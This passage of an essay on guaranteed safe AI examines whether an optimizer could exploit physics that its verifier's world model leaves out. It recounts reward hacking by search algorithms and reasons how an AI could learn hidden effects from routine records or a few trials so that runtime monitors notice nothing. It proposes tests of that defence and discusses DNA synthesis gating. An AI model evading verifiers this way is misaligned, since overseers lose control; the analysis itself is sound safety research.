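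In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model and tried again. The next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects newer examples. AI agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Other agents shoved ramps through the walls so their opponents could not use them.

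These stories are good evidence that searches find gaps their designers overlooked, but they don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

A trick that works only in a simulator can still be dangerous, since the braking software would presumably have wrecked a real aircraft. But a trial on real equipment exposes such a trick, because it doesn't work there. A plan that relies on a real effect missing from the model passes the trial. The tone detector passed its tests on the real chip because it used the chip's physics. The tank's contaminated batches finished early, which made the supplier look like a good choice. A successful trial is therefore weak evidence that a plan works for the reasons given in the model.

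### Stumbling on an effect or aiming at it

Whether a system can aim at an unmodelled effect depends on where it gets its information. Suppose a verifier has approved 1,000 circuit layouts that score equally well in the model, but one would perform better on the real chip because of electromagnetic coupling that the model leaves out.

| How the system chooses a layout | Chance that it picks the one that uses the coupling |
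|---|---|
| By the model's scores alone | 1 in 1,000 |
| By trying all 1,000 on the real chip and keeping the best | Nearly certain |
| By using its own knowledge of the coupling | Nearly certain, perhaps with no trials |

A planner confined to the verified model cannot select for the coupling, because the coupling does not affect any number the planner receives. It can only produce the coupling by accident. But such an accident may be much more likely than one in 1,000 if the effect tends to accompany something the model rewards. For example, suppose the model gives higher scores to smaller circuits. Wires couple more strongly when they run close together, so a planner that keeps shrinking the circuit will keep strengthening the coupling.

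Thompson's program contained no knowledge of physics either, but its scores came from the real chip and so included the effects of everything the digital model left out. The AI that chose the tank's supplier learned from real batches in the same way. Designers could prevent this by scoring plans only in the verified model, but the system could not then learn from experience, which is a serious drawback in a plant where conditions change.

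This precaution also doesn't address knowledge the system already has. An AI trained on engineering textbooks would know about electromagnetic coupling before it saw the chip. If the coupling served one of the AI's own goals, the AI could propose the one layout in 1,000 that has it, and the verifier would approve that layout as it would any of the other 999. Ammann's rule of accepting only provably unique answers would remove this choice, but the accepted layout could still have the coupling by accident.

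None of the genetic algorithms described above had a purpose of this kind or had to get its designs past a verifier. They are evidence about what happens when designs are selected by their real results. The case of an AI that aims at an effect it knows about rests on reasoning instead.

### Antennas and radio circuits designed by AI

AI now designs real radio hardware, including power amplifiers for 30 to 120 gigahertz, according to *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026). Many of the new designs are "pixelated", meaning the AI decides whether to put metal in each square of a grid. The results can look as odd as Thompson's circuit. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) notes that such layouts contain floating islands of metal and squares that touch only at their corners.

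The designers check these layouts with simulations of the electromagnetic fields, which include the coupling between separate pieces of metal. On an ordinary circuit diagram, which omits this coupling, a floating island would seem to do nothing, like Thompson's unconnected cells. The digital model in 1996 also left this effect out, and the designers here include it by using a finer level of description. This is feasible because the structures are small and the relevant physics is well understood.

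Full simulations are slow, so designers usually train a faster, cruder model to imitate them and use it to guide the search. In *Physics-Augmented Graph Transformers for Patch-Antenna Forward and Inverse Design* (2026), the chosen antennas did worse in full simulation than the fast model had predicted, because that model was less accurate on unfamiliar shapes. In *Multi-Label Classification with Constrained Search for Inverse Design* (2026), only 60% of 220 generated antennas had a resonance that met the standard in full simulation. These are mild versions of the simulator errors, and they were detected by running the full simulation.

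Some teams also built their designs. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer*, trained an AI on simulations of 500,000 random layouts, then made and measured some of the antennas it proposed. Quite different layouts gave the desired response. *Unsupervised Surrogate-Assisted Synthesis of Free-Form Planar Antenna Topologies for IoT Applications* (2026) reports measurements that differed from simulation by 0.02 to 1.42 decibels. The largest difference is a factor of about 1.4 in reflected power. Two of the antennas slightly missed the requirement to reflect no more than a tenth of the power.

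The antennas did not appear to depend on physics missing from the simulation in either case. We should expect this, because the search received no scores from real hardware. Unmodelled effects could affect the finished antennas but not the search's choice of design, so they showed up as small errors.

*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) warns that its method remains subject to simulation error and is not sufficient validation for safety-critical use, and it calls for physical tests as well. Such tests would show whether an antenna performs worse than its simulation, but they would reveal other problems only if they measured the right effect. Measuring reflection, for instance, would not detect interference with a valve controller across the room.

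## Does exploiting unmodelled physics require experiments that would be noticed?

Thompson's search tried about 250,000 circuits on a real chip before ending with one that relied on the chip's hidden physics. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI could argue from this that an optimizer has to run experiments to learn how a level of description behaves before it can use one that the world model leaves out. Those experiments would use energy, materials and time, which even a macroscale model includes, so people would notice them and could step in before any harm.

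This defence consists of two claims, that the optimizer needs experiments and that somebody would notice them. It needs both. An AI that works out a hidden effect by reasoning alone runs no experiments, and an AI that learns from a plant's everyday records does nothing unusual. (Neither claim helps against a hidden effect that the optimizer triggers by accident.)

### Three kinds of ignorance

How much an optimizer has to learn depends on why the model is incomplete.

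Sometimes a model leaves out a law because nobody knows it. If Carroll is right, any undiscovered law either needs particle energies far above those of everyday life or has effects too weak to matter there. To exploit such a law, an AI would have to discover it and then create the conditions in which it matters. That would probably require a large particle accelerator, so the defence is strong in this case.

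More often, engineers know the law and leave it out of the model to save effort. The defence of noticing an AI's experiments is weakest in these cases, because the AI may not need any. For example, the digital model of a chip omits electromagnetic coupling, although physicists have known the equations since the 1860s. An AI that has read a textbook knows that coupling exists, and if it also has the chip's layout, it can calculate where the coupling will be strongest. AI-designed antennas have mostly performed close to their simulations the first time anyone built them.

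In other cases, people know the laws but not the details of a particular system. Chemists know that traces of metal can speed up a reaction, but the tank's designers don't know which metals are in a supplier's material. Reasoning alone can't reveal what is in a particular drum, so somebody has to measure it, but that measurement may already be in a file the AI can read.

### What an AI could infer from existing data

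davidad expected the scientific part of the world model to consist mostly of science that people already understand. It might need some patches, where an AI could deduce from existing evidence that the accepted theory is wrong. But davidad's intuition was that few such holes exist, because "unknown physics questions are mostly underdetermined by known data". davidad thought this would hold even for a reasoner with far more computing power than any real one, and possibly for one with no limit at all.

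The short story *That Alien Message* (2008), by Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggests that exploiting unmodelled physics does not require noticeable experiments. In the story, stars flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures of another universe at one bit a second. A new picture arrives only every ten years, but the humans studying them are much cleverer than we are, and after three pictures they have worked out most of the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as a hypothesis, by the third frame.

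titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied that the webcam does not record the necessary information. Two apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To measure such a small force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. Nobody performs that experiment by accident. A commenter objected that the equations of general relativity take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images supply megabytes. But most of those megabytes have nothing to do with gravity. In titotal's comparison, a 400-megapixel camera reveals no more than a cheap one if the lens cap is on.

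Bayes' theorem shows what existing data can and can't do. For two theories A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The left side is the odds between the theories after seeing the data, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. If both theories predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, however clever the reasoner is. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, writing that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. In the story, two rival theories remain after the first picture and ten years of study by the best minds on Earth. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, decide between them.

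So the two views conflict less than they seem to. One can infer a great deal from little data if the data depend on the thing in question. For undiscovered laws there is a good reason to think that most existing data do not. Carroll's argument is that physics above the cutoff hardly affects anything below it. That is why engineers can ignore such physics, and it is also why everyday measurements say so little about it. (There are exceptions, such as the motions of galaxies, which known matter and the accepted theory of gravity can't explain.)

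None of this makes the tank safer, because a plant's records depend strongly on what is in the suppliers' materials, so an AI can learn a lot from the records. An online argument about how quickly AI could develop molecular machines also concerned how much can be learned from existing data. One commenter expected years of laboratory work, whether a person or a machine did it, because the field has too little data for a clever reader to exploit. Another replied that the limits of today's simulation software are weak evidence about the best possible methods. The first point matters more here, because better software can't supply a missing measurement.

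ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) gives some evidence on how well AI finds unfamiliar laws when it can experiment. AI agents explored five simulated worlds, each with about five rules unlike any on Earth, using three to six simulated instruments. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world. Neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology and genetics worlds. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and stronger models have come out since. The agents could experiment for up to 24 hours, so the test doesn't show what they could have inferred without experiments.

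### How many trials a search takes

Suppose exactly one of a million possible designs produces the effect an AI wants. If each trial shows only whether the tested design works, the AI will need about 500,000 trials on average. If each trial rules out half of the remaining designs, about 20 trials are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A trial could rule out half if the designs were settings of a single dial and each trial showed whether the setting was too high or too low.

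Theory can rule out many designs before any are tested. If it cuts the million designs to 100, the AI needs about 50 pass-or-fail trials of single designs, or 7 trials that each halve the list. No series of yes-or-no tests can do better on average than halving, another limit Yudkowsky mentions. But a test can have more than two outcomes, and a laboratory can run thousands of tests at once.

Often more than one design works. If a fraction h of the designs worth testing work, finding the first one takes 1/h trials on average. The defence therefore depends on how large h is before the AI has run any experiments of its own.

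### Proteins designed without laboratory feedback

Protein design provides good measurements of h. Researchers want *binders*, proteins that stick to a chosen target protein, because many drugs work this way. Quantum mechanics governs binding, but nobody can calculate directly from its laws whether a new protein will bind, so designers use AI models trained on known proteins.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave Anthropic's AI models a list of targets, a computing budget and one or two days. In each of several campaigns, the models chose where on each target to bind, installed public design software and delivered 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made the designs exactly as delivered. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 bound. The models found binders for 14 of the 15 targets, and 49% of their first choices worked.

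Other teams report a wide range of success rates. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports 10% to 100%, depending on the target, and *SeedProteo* (2025) reports 70% to 80% on two targets. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a harder target. An earlier campaign had tested 30 designs against it without success, but an AI agent produced 90 designs, of which six were good binders.

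| Designs | Success rate | Average trials per success |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection of 3,532 earlier designs | 11% | 9 |
| Anthropic's models, 15 targets | 27% | 4 |
| Anthropic's models, first choices only | 49% | 2 |
| *SeedProteo*, two targets | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |
| The harder target | 6.7% | 15 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the targets and standards for success differ. But early campaigns tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any binders, according to Shanehsazzadeh, so the number of trials has fallen about a thousandfold or more. Better prediction accounts for much of the drop. *BoltzGen* (Stark, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports binders for two targets among 14 designs that the software had picked from 120,000. Similar tests found no binders with an earlier version, in which a fault had made the ranking almost random.

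These results count heavily against the claim that an AI needs experiments of its own. The design models did depend on experiments, because they learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. But those laboratories published their results, and an AI that uses them today leaves no new trace. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans likewise read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had.

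Designers still need laboratory tests. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, an analysis of 3,766 tested designs, found a score that predicts success better than the usual ones, but its performance varied by target. *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, from April 2026, reports that most designs still fail and that the usual scores do not reliably predict which ones will. Stark and colleagues also point out that binding doesn't show that a protein will reach its target in the body, remain stable there or have the desired effect.

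A long plan made without tests is therefore unlikely to work. If it has five steps, each with an independent 49% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 3% chance. An AI could improve the odds by trying many versions of each step, but those trials would be experiments.

### Where trials did the work

Prediction is much weaker for *aptamers*, short strands of DNA that fold and stick to a target. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) let AI agents at Google design about 1,000 strands at a time, see the laboratory results and try again. Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per strand.

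| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26% | 42% |
| Myoglobin | 10% | 4% | 34% |

The team also checked whether software could have replaced the experiments. For each of 12 scores, they measured how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 50%. Ten of the 12 did no better than 52%. The other two reached 73% and 76%, but they measure only how well a strand folds and do not take the target into account.

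The early failures came from details of the experiment. Every strand needed standard end pieces so that the laboratory could copy it, and in the first thrombin round these end pieces stuck to the part the agents had designed. In the second myoglobin round, about four-fifths of the strands that bound to anything also stuck to other proteins. The agents traced this to one family of shapes and mostly stopped using those shapes. An AI with perfect knowledge of chemistry might have foreseen both problems, but these agents needed the experimental results to discover them.

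So the agents needed a laboratory, but only for a short search. It took three rounds and a few thousand strands, whereas conventional selection starts with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ random molecules.

Predictions and automated experiments can both be wrong. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 materials that calculations had marked as stable, and originally reported 41 successes in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the reported successes, the calculations had assumed an orderly arrangement of atoms, while the real product was probably a known material with its atoms mixed at random. An AI trying to exploit an unmodelled effect can make similar mistakes, and may need more trials to discover them.

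### What would show up in the records

The number of trials in an experiment is a poor guide to how visible the experiment is. A macroscale model of a chemical plant might record the plant's energy use, its input materials, the time each batch takes and the batches that fail. A particle accelerator would stand out in any such record. A round of aptamer tests would appear as an expense of about $3,000 and ten days of routine laboratory work. Thompson's trials all ran on one chip on a bench.

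Failed trials would be more likely to be noticed if they had large effects. A failed trial in the tank could ruin a batch, whereas a protein that fails to bind does nothing. If each trial independently has a probability p of being noticed, n trials all go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Trials | Unnoticed if p is 1% | Unnoticed if p is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.98% |
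| 50 | 61% | 99.95% |
| 500,000 | Practically never | 0.7% |

An AI that searches blindly needs so many trials that the search will be noticed even if each trial is almost invisible. If it starts from good theory, it needs few trials and will probably go unnoticed, even if one trial in 100 attracts attention. The claim that experiments would be noticed is therefore weakest in the same cases as the claim that they are required, where the AI already knows most of what it needs.

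Ordinary work can also supply the data. Suppose one supplier's material shortens the tank's batches by 2%, and batch times normally vary by about 5%. By a standard statistical formula, an AI needs about 100 batches from each of two suppliers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A plant that makes ten batches a day produces those 200 batches in less than three weeks. Collecting the data this way uses no extra energy and causes no batch to fail. A runtime monitor would raise no alarm, because every reading would be within its normal range.

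Agents do use such records when they can. In ARIA's early tests, some looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of running new experiments. ARIA considered this reasonable but had to isolate the attempts from each other to keep the test fair.

The plant could hide the suppliers' names from the AI, but would lose anything useful the AI might have learned about them. Assigning suppliers to batches at random would make matters worse, because it would give the AI a better experiment for learning how the suppliers differ.

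However, ordinary records cover only normal operating conditions. If the tank has always run between 60 °C and 80 °C, its records contain no direct evidence of what happens at 110 °C. An AI whose plan depends on that has to rely on theory, find records from another plant or heat the tank, and people would notice the heating. So the second claim is most convincing for effects that appear only far outside normal operation. The trace metal's effect was not of this kind, since it shortened batches from the first day.

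### Two arguments that dangerous effects must be predictable

Two other arguments are meant to show that an AI can't get far ahead of what people can model. One is the earlier argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that reliable planning requires accurate prediction, so accurate models must be possible. But the protein results show that a planner can also be reliable despite poor predictions, by making many attempts and keeping what works. Only about a quarter of the designs that Anthropic's models chose worked, but with an average of 88 designs per target, over several campaigns, the models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. A verifier can't make up for poor predictions this way, because approving even one harmful plan may be unacceptable.

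The argument is stronger when combined with the defence about experiments. To carry out a long plan, an AI needs either an accurate model, which would show that such a model can exist, or trials, which people might notice. This constrains the AI, but people may be unable to read or obtain its model, and its trials may look like ordinary work.

People have long exploited processes that nobody could simulate. For example, they brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. This counts against the other argument, from the commenter with experience in quantum chemistry, that no AI can exploit what nobody can simulate.

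Nature provides an even clearer example. For more than a billion years, bacteria have turned nitrogen from the air into ammonia with an enzyme called nitrogenase, which has a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms at its centre. According to *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers, 2026), an influential 2016 article proposed using quantum computers to work out the reaction, which had so far proved intractable for ordinary computers.

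Evolution found nitrogenase through an immense number of trials, and brewers learned from their failures. These examples refute the commenter's argument, but they support the claim that exploiting something one can't calculate takes experiments. The commenter would be right about an AI that could only calculate, with no laboratory and no records of other people's experiments.

### A test of the defence

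ARIA's invented worlds suggest how researchers could test both claims. They could simulate a plant with two levels and give the verifier only the upper one. The lower level would contain a hidden effect that raises output but eventually causes harm, and the researchers would reward AI agents for output.

The hidden effect should come in three versions: a law unlike any on Earth, a textbook law that the verifier's model omits, and a textbook law whose strength depends on unknown details of the plant. For each version, some agents would get no data, some would get old production records, and some could run their own experiments. The researchers would count how many trials the agents needed before their plans used the effect more often than expected by chance.

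A second team would then see only the energy, materials and time each run used and the batches that failed, and would try to identify the runs in which an agent had been investigating the hidden effect. The defence would look good if agents rarely exploited the effect without experiments and the second team usually caught them in time. It would fail if agents could exploit the effect using old records alone, or if the second team did no better than guessing.

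The researchers should repeat the test on real equipment, since a simulated plant contains only the hidden effects that someone programmed into it. Programmable chips like Thompson's would be a cheap and harmless place to start.

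## Self-replication: when something too small to model grows large

The contaminant could double the heat in the tank, but it stayed at a few parts per million, whereas living things multiply. Engineers leave small things out of a coarse model on the assumption that those things will stay negligible. Replication can break that assumption, which makes it the hardest case for guaranteed safe AI.

Suppose the tank's coolant is river water, and a few bacteria settle on the wall of the jacket. The engineers are right that these first cells have no effect on the flow of heat, but the cells multiply into a film of slime that insulates the wall. If the film cuts the jacket's heat removal by a third, then at 80 °C the jacket removes 40 kilowatts instead of 60. The reaction also releases 40 kilowatts, so the proof that the tank must cool down no longer holds.

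This example is fairly mild because plant operators know about slime and treat their cooling water, and the film grows slowly enough that they can notice it from the thermometer. Other replicators multiply faster or are harder to see.

### Fifty doublings

A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and a kilogram is 10¹⁵ times as much. Since 2⁵⁰ is slightly more than 10¹⁵, one cell needs about 50 doublings to become a kilogram of cells. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so this would take about 17 hours if the food never ran out.

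| Total mass | Doublings from one cell | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a gram | 20 | 7 hours |
| 1 gram | 40 | 13 hours |
| 1 kilogram | 50 | 17 hours |
| 1 tonne | 60 | 20 hours |
| The mass of the Earth | 132 | 44 hours |

An instrument that detects one gram of cells would show nothing for 13 hours, leaving a little over three hours before the cells weighed a kilogram. Making the instrument a thousand times as sensitive would add only about three more hours of warning. A monitor can still meet the condition that detection and recovery finish before irreversible harm.

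Errors in a model grow in the same way. Suppose the prediction starts with an error of at most e₀, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most η. After n steps, the error is at most

Lⁿe₀ + η(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

If L is 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds e₀ + 10η. If L is 2, the initial error alone grows by a factor of 10¹⁵ in 50 steps. The bound is still correct, but it soon becomes too wide to be useful. Predicting the mass of cells to within a gram after 50 doublings would require knowing the starting mass to within a thousandth of a cell, which in practice means knowing that there are no cells.

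### Just above one and just below

Cells also die, and patients recover without infecting anybody. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of successors that each copy leaves, such as new patients per patient. Starting from one copy, the average size of generation n is Rⁿ. If R is below 1, the average total over all generations is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Average size of generation 1,000 | Average total, if nothing runs out |
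|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Practically zero | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 21,000 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2 × 10⁴¹ | No limit |

If a model leaves out a replicator with an R of 0.99, the error is limited. Each copy that gets in leads to about 100 in total, so a thousand lead to about 100,000, and the damage stays proportional to the number that got in.

That proportion no longer holds when each copy makes an average of 1.01 new copies. Under the simplest assumptions about chance, about 98% of single introductions still die out. The other 2% keep growing until something stops them, and a thousand introductions will almost certainly include at least one of these.

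So an estimate that R is 0.95, give or take 0.1, sets no upper limit on the harm. An error of the same relative size in the tank's heat release would only require a little more coolant.

Engineers can keep some replicators below this threshold. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Designers make sure that once the control rods are in, each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. They can do this because neutrons don't evolve and physicists have measured how they behave in the reactor's materials.

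Infections are harder to predict because R, the average number of people each patient infects, depends on the surroundings as well as on the organism. If each patient would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, the same infection dies out where more than 14 people in 15 are immune, so the organism's genome alone can't show whether the infection will spread.

### Food, heat and space

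No colony ever reaches the mass of the Earth, because large-scale physics stops it much earlier.

*Food* gives the firmest limit. Carbon makes up about half the dry weight of known cells, so a sealed flask containing 10 grams of carbon can never hold more than about 20 grams of cells by dry weight, however fast they divide. This is the same kind of bound as the energy limit on the sealed device in the water bath.

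Heat limits the rate of growth. A kilogram of cells that doubled every 20 minutes would give off roughly 500 watts. If the heat could not escape, the cells would warm by about 7 degrees a minute and soon die.

Space limits growth because cells in the middle of a lump get no food or oxygen. Only an outer layer grows, so the lump's radius increases at a steady rate and its mass grows with the cube of time instead of exponentially.

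These limits make a strong guarantee possible for a sealed flask. Outside the flask, the food supply includes every living thing the organism can feed on, and wind, water and travellers can spread it into many small colonies with plenty of space. Harm usually comes well before the limits apply. For example, an infection can kill a person long before it runs out of food.

### What a sequence does not reveal

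Some proponents have suggested proving that a new biological design is harmless before anyone makes it. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI for biochemical design "would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues give one example of an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful applications of a given genetic sequence stays below a conservative bound. Its world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease.

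Dickson replied that nobody has attempted a predictive model of this kind. A sequence can do harm in several ways, and it is extremely hard to predict even whether a virus would harm people. According to Dickson, the only way to do so precisely is to simulate the virus and a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and noted that researchers had recently found RNA in the human gut whose purpose nobody knows.

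The commenter who compared safety proofs to ruling out an unknown bug in somebody else's server considered DNA a much harder version of the same problem. The proof would have to cover every indirect effect the DNA might have in a world far less well understood than software.

A sound model wouldn't need the full simulation, but Dickson argues that even a much weaker guarantee, with 50% confidence, would probably take almost as much modelling. This argument seems wrong for narrow questions, such as Ammann's question of whether a virus can enter a human cell. It is more plausible for the broad question of whether a sequence could harm anyone.

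Replication adds another difficulty. The descendants differ from the original organism, and a better simulation of the original wouldn't solve that. A kilogram of bacteria contains about 10¹⁵ cells. If one division in a thousand introduces a copying error, a single round of division produces about 10¹² errors. For a genome of five million letters, that is enough for every possible one-letter change to occur tens of thousands of times. The variants that grow best then take over. Like Thompson's genetic algorithm, this process tests its candidates in the real world. A proof about the original organism does not automatically cover its descendants.

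If the designers instead use a model that allows for any harm biology could do, it can't rule out that the bacteria in a pot of yoghurt will one day cause disease, or that a new variety of wheat will become a weed. The verifier would then have to forbid vaccines, bread and the sowing of crops, which would make the guarantee vacuous.

### Controlling the gate

Omohundro's answer to Dickson was that people need not predict what a sequence will do if they can control which sequences get made. He agreed that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a sequence is harmful, and thought the burden should fall on whoever wants to make it. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already need a committee's permission for some work. Omohundro would build a similar rule into the machines that make DNA:

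1. A governing body approves a sequence and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The machine checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.
3. If the signature is valid, the machine makes the sequence. Otherwise it refuses.
4. If sensors detect that somebody is tampering with the machine, it erases its own keys.

The proof would then have to show that the machine makes nothing unsigned, which is a claim about electronics, not disease. Omohundro later insisted that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. But their 2023 paper is easy to read as proposing one, since it says that synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

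This is the best answer on biology that anyone in the debate has given. It replaces a question nobody can answer with one engineers know how to work on, and it refuses unfamiliar sequences by default. People still have to decide what to sign, and they can be wrong. The machine also has physical levels that a proof about its logic leaves out, so that proof could fail as the proofs about computer memory did. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors for temperature, radiation, electric fields and more, with a proof that the machine detects every physically possible attack, but no such proof exists. They also concede that attackers could easily disable a device that shuts itself down when attacked.

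Replication makes the gate's failures more harmful, because the gate controls only the first copy. Suppose an organism would be introduced a thousand times without the gate, and the gate stops all but one of those introductions. If R is 0.99, the expected harm falls a thousandfold. If R is 1.01, the chance that the organism takes hold falls from near certainty to 2%. But if R is 2, the one introduction that gets through has about an 80% chance of taking hold, and the organism can then spread without a machine.

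### Where synthesis screening stands

Existing controls are much weaker than Omohundro's gate. Companies that sell DNA mostly check orders against known hazards, whereas Omohundro wants machines to make only what someone has approved. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls synthesis the natural place for a safeguard because a digital design becomes a physical molecule there. The paper also warns that AI-assisted design could weaken screening that relies on similarity to known hazards.

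Experts first recommended in 2006 that companies screen all DNA synthesis orders, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). The paper estimates that members of an industry consortium voluntarily monitor about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. The system it describes screens orders automatically and gives authorized laboratories certificates that let them obtain restricted DNA, which is a step towards signed orders.

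In the United States, DNA synthesis screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government later made it a condition of research funding, then reversed course in 2025 and left the rules uncertain. In January 2026, two senators introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would require the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of companies that make DNA in signing an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

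A new federal policy followed on 5 November 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Biosecurity experts welcomed the change from voluntary to mandatory screening, but noted that the policy has gaps and that the responsible agency may lack the money to carry it out.

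The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to include them. The policy also applies only in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that suppliers abroad may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.

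Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench matter most for Omohundro's plan, because no supplier sees the order. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* finds gaps in the rules for them, but reports that today's machines are not yet a practical alternative to central suppliers. *Synthesis Tamper-evident Attestation and Molecular Provenance (STAMP)* proposes putting secure hardware in each machine and writing a cryptographic mark into all the DNA it makes. The mark would help investigators trace DNA by showing that it came from a registered machine that nobody had tampered with, but it would not by itself limit what a machine makes.

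### Sterilization and the prion

Hospitals have long relied on a guarantee about replicators that involves no prediction of what an organism would do. They heat instruments in pressurized steam until it is extremely unlikely that anything on them is still alive. If N₀ spores are present at the start, the average number alive after t minutes is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

where D is the time it takes to kill nine-tenths of them. Suppose there are a million spores and D is 1.5 minutes, a typical figure for very tough spores in steam at 121 °C. After 9 minutes, one spore survives on average. After 18 minutes the average is 0.000001, which means a one-in-a-million chance that any spore has survived.

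Because steam kills spores exponentially, starting with a billion spores instead of a million would add only 4.5 minutes to the time needed for the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the organism is harmless or deadly, because the steam destroys molecules that every cell needs. It does depend heavily on D. If D were 3 minutes instead of 1.5, one spore would survive the 18 minutes on average. Engineers therefore test the process on some of the toughest spores known and assume that nothing infectious is tougher.

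Prions showed that this assumption was wrong. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too. It has no genes and is not alive, so it cannot be killed in the usual sense. In 1977, doctors in Zurich reported that two young patients had developed Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal prion disease of the brain. Surgeons had placed electrodes in both patients' brains after using the same electrodes on a patient with the disease. The hospital had disinfected the electrodes with alcohol and formaldehyde vapour, a standard procedure at the time. Later experiments showed that prions can also survive steam treatments that reliably kill spores.

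The sterilization calculations were correct for killing organisms, but the harm came from the shape of a protein. Running the usual process for a few more minutes would not solve the problem, because D had been measured for spores. Health authorities introduced harsher treatments and told hospitals to set aside or destroy some instruments.

Still, doctors have traced only about six cases of the disease to contaminated electrodes or surgical instruments, while sterilization has prevented an enormous number of infections. Prions multiply inside a brain but rarely pass between patients this way, so R between patients is far below 1. This low transmission rate kept the harm from leaving prions out of the model small, though nobody had used it in designing the sterilization process.

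### A medicine that changed its crystals

Replication can also cause trouble without biology. In 1996, the American company Abbott began selling ritonavir, an HIV medicine. Abbott's chemists knew of one crystal form of the drug. In 1998, some capsules failed a routine dissolution test, and the chemists discovered a second form in which the same molecules packed together differently. The new form was more stable and much less soluble.

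The capsules contained ritonavir in solution, at a concentration too low for the old crystals to form but several times higher than the solution could hold once the new crystals appeared. A tiny seed of the new form gave other molecules a surface where they could join in the same arrangement, and crystals that broke apart became new seeds. The new form soon spread through the American plant. Scientists who had worked with it visited a plant in Italy that still made the old form, and the new form appeared there soon afterwards. Abbott had to withdraw the capsules, and patients took a bad-tasting liquid until the company developed a new version.

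A model that described the medicine only by its chemical composition could not have distinguished the two forms, since both consist of the same molecule. This is the same problem as the tank's hidden bit, except that one contaminated batch can contaminate the next. But the dissolution test caught the problem without anyone knowing the cause, because it measured the property that patients needed, which is good evidence for monitoring. The crystals' spread was also strictly limited, because they could convert only ritonavir.

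### The warning about mirror life

*Mirror life* is the best evidence that people can foresee a danger from a replicator without simulating it. Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that natural life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. None exists, evolution could not produce one from existing life, and WHO estimates that the ability to create one is at least a decade away.

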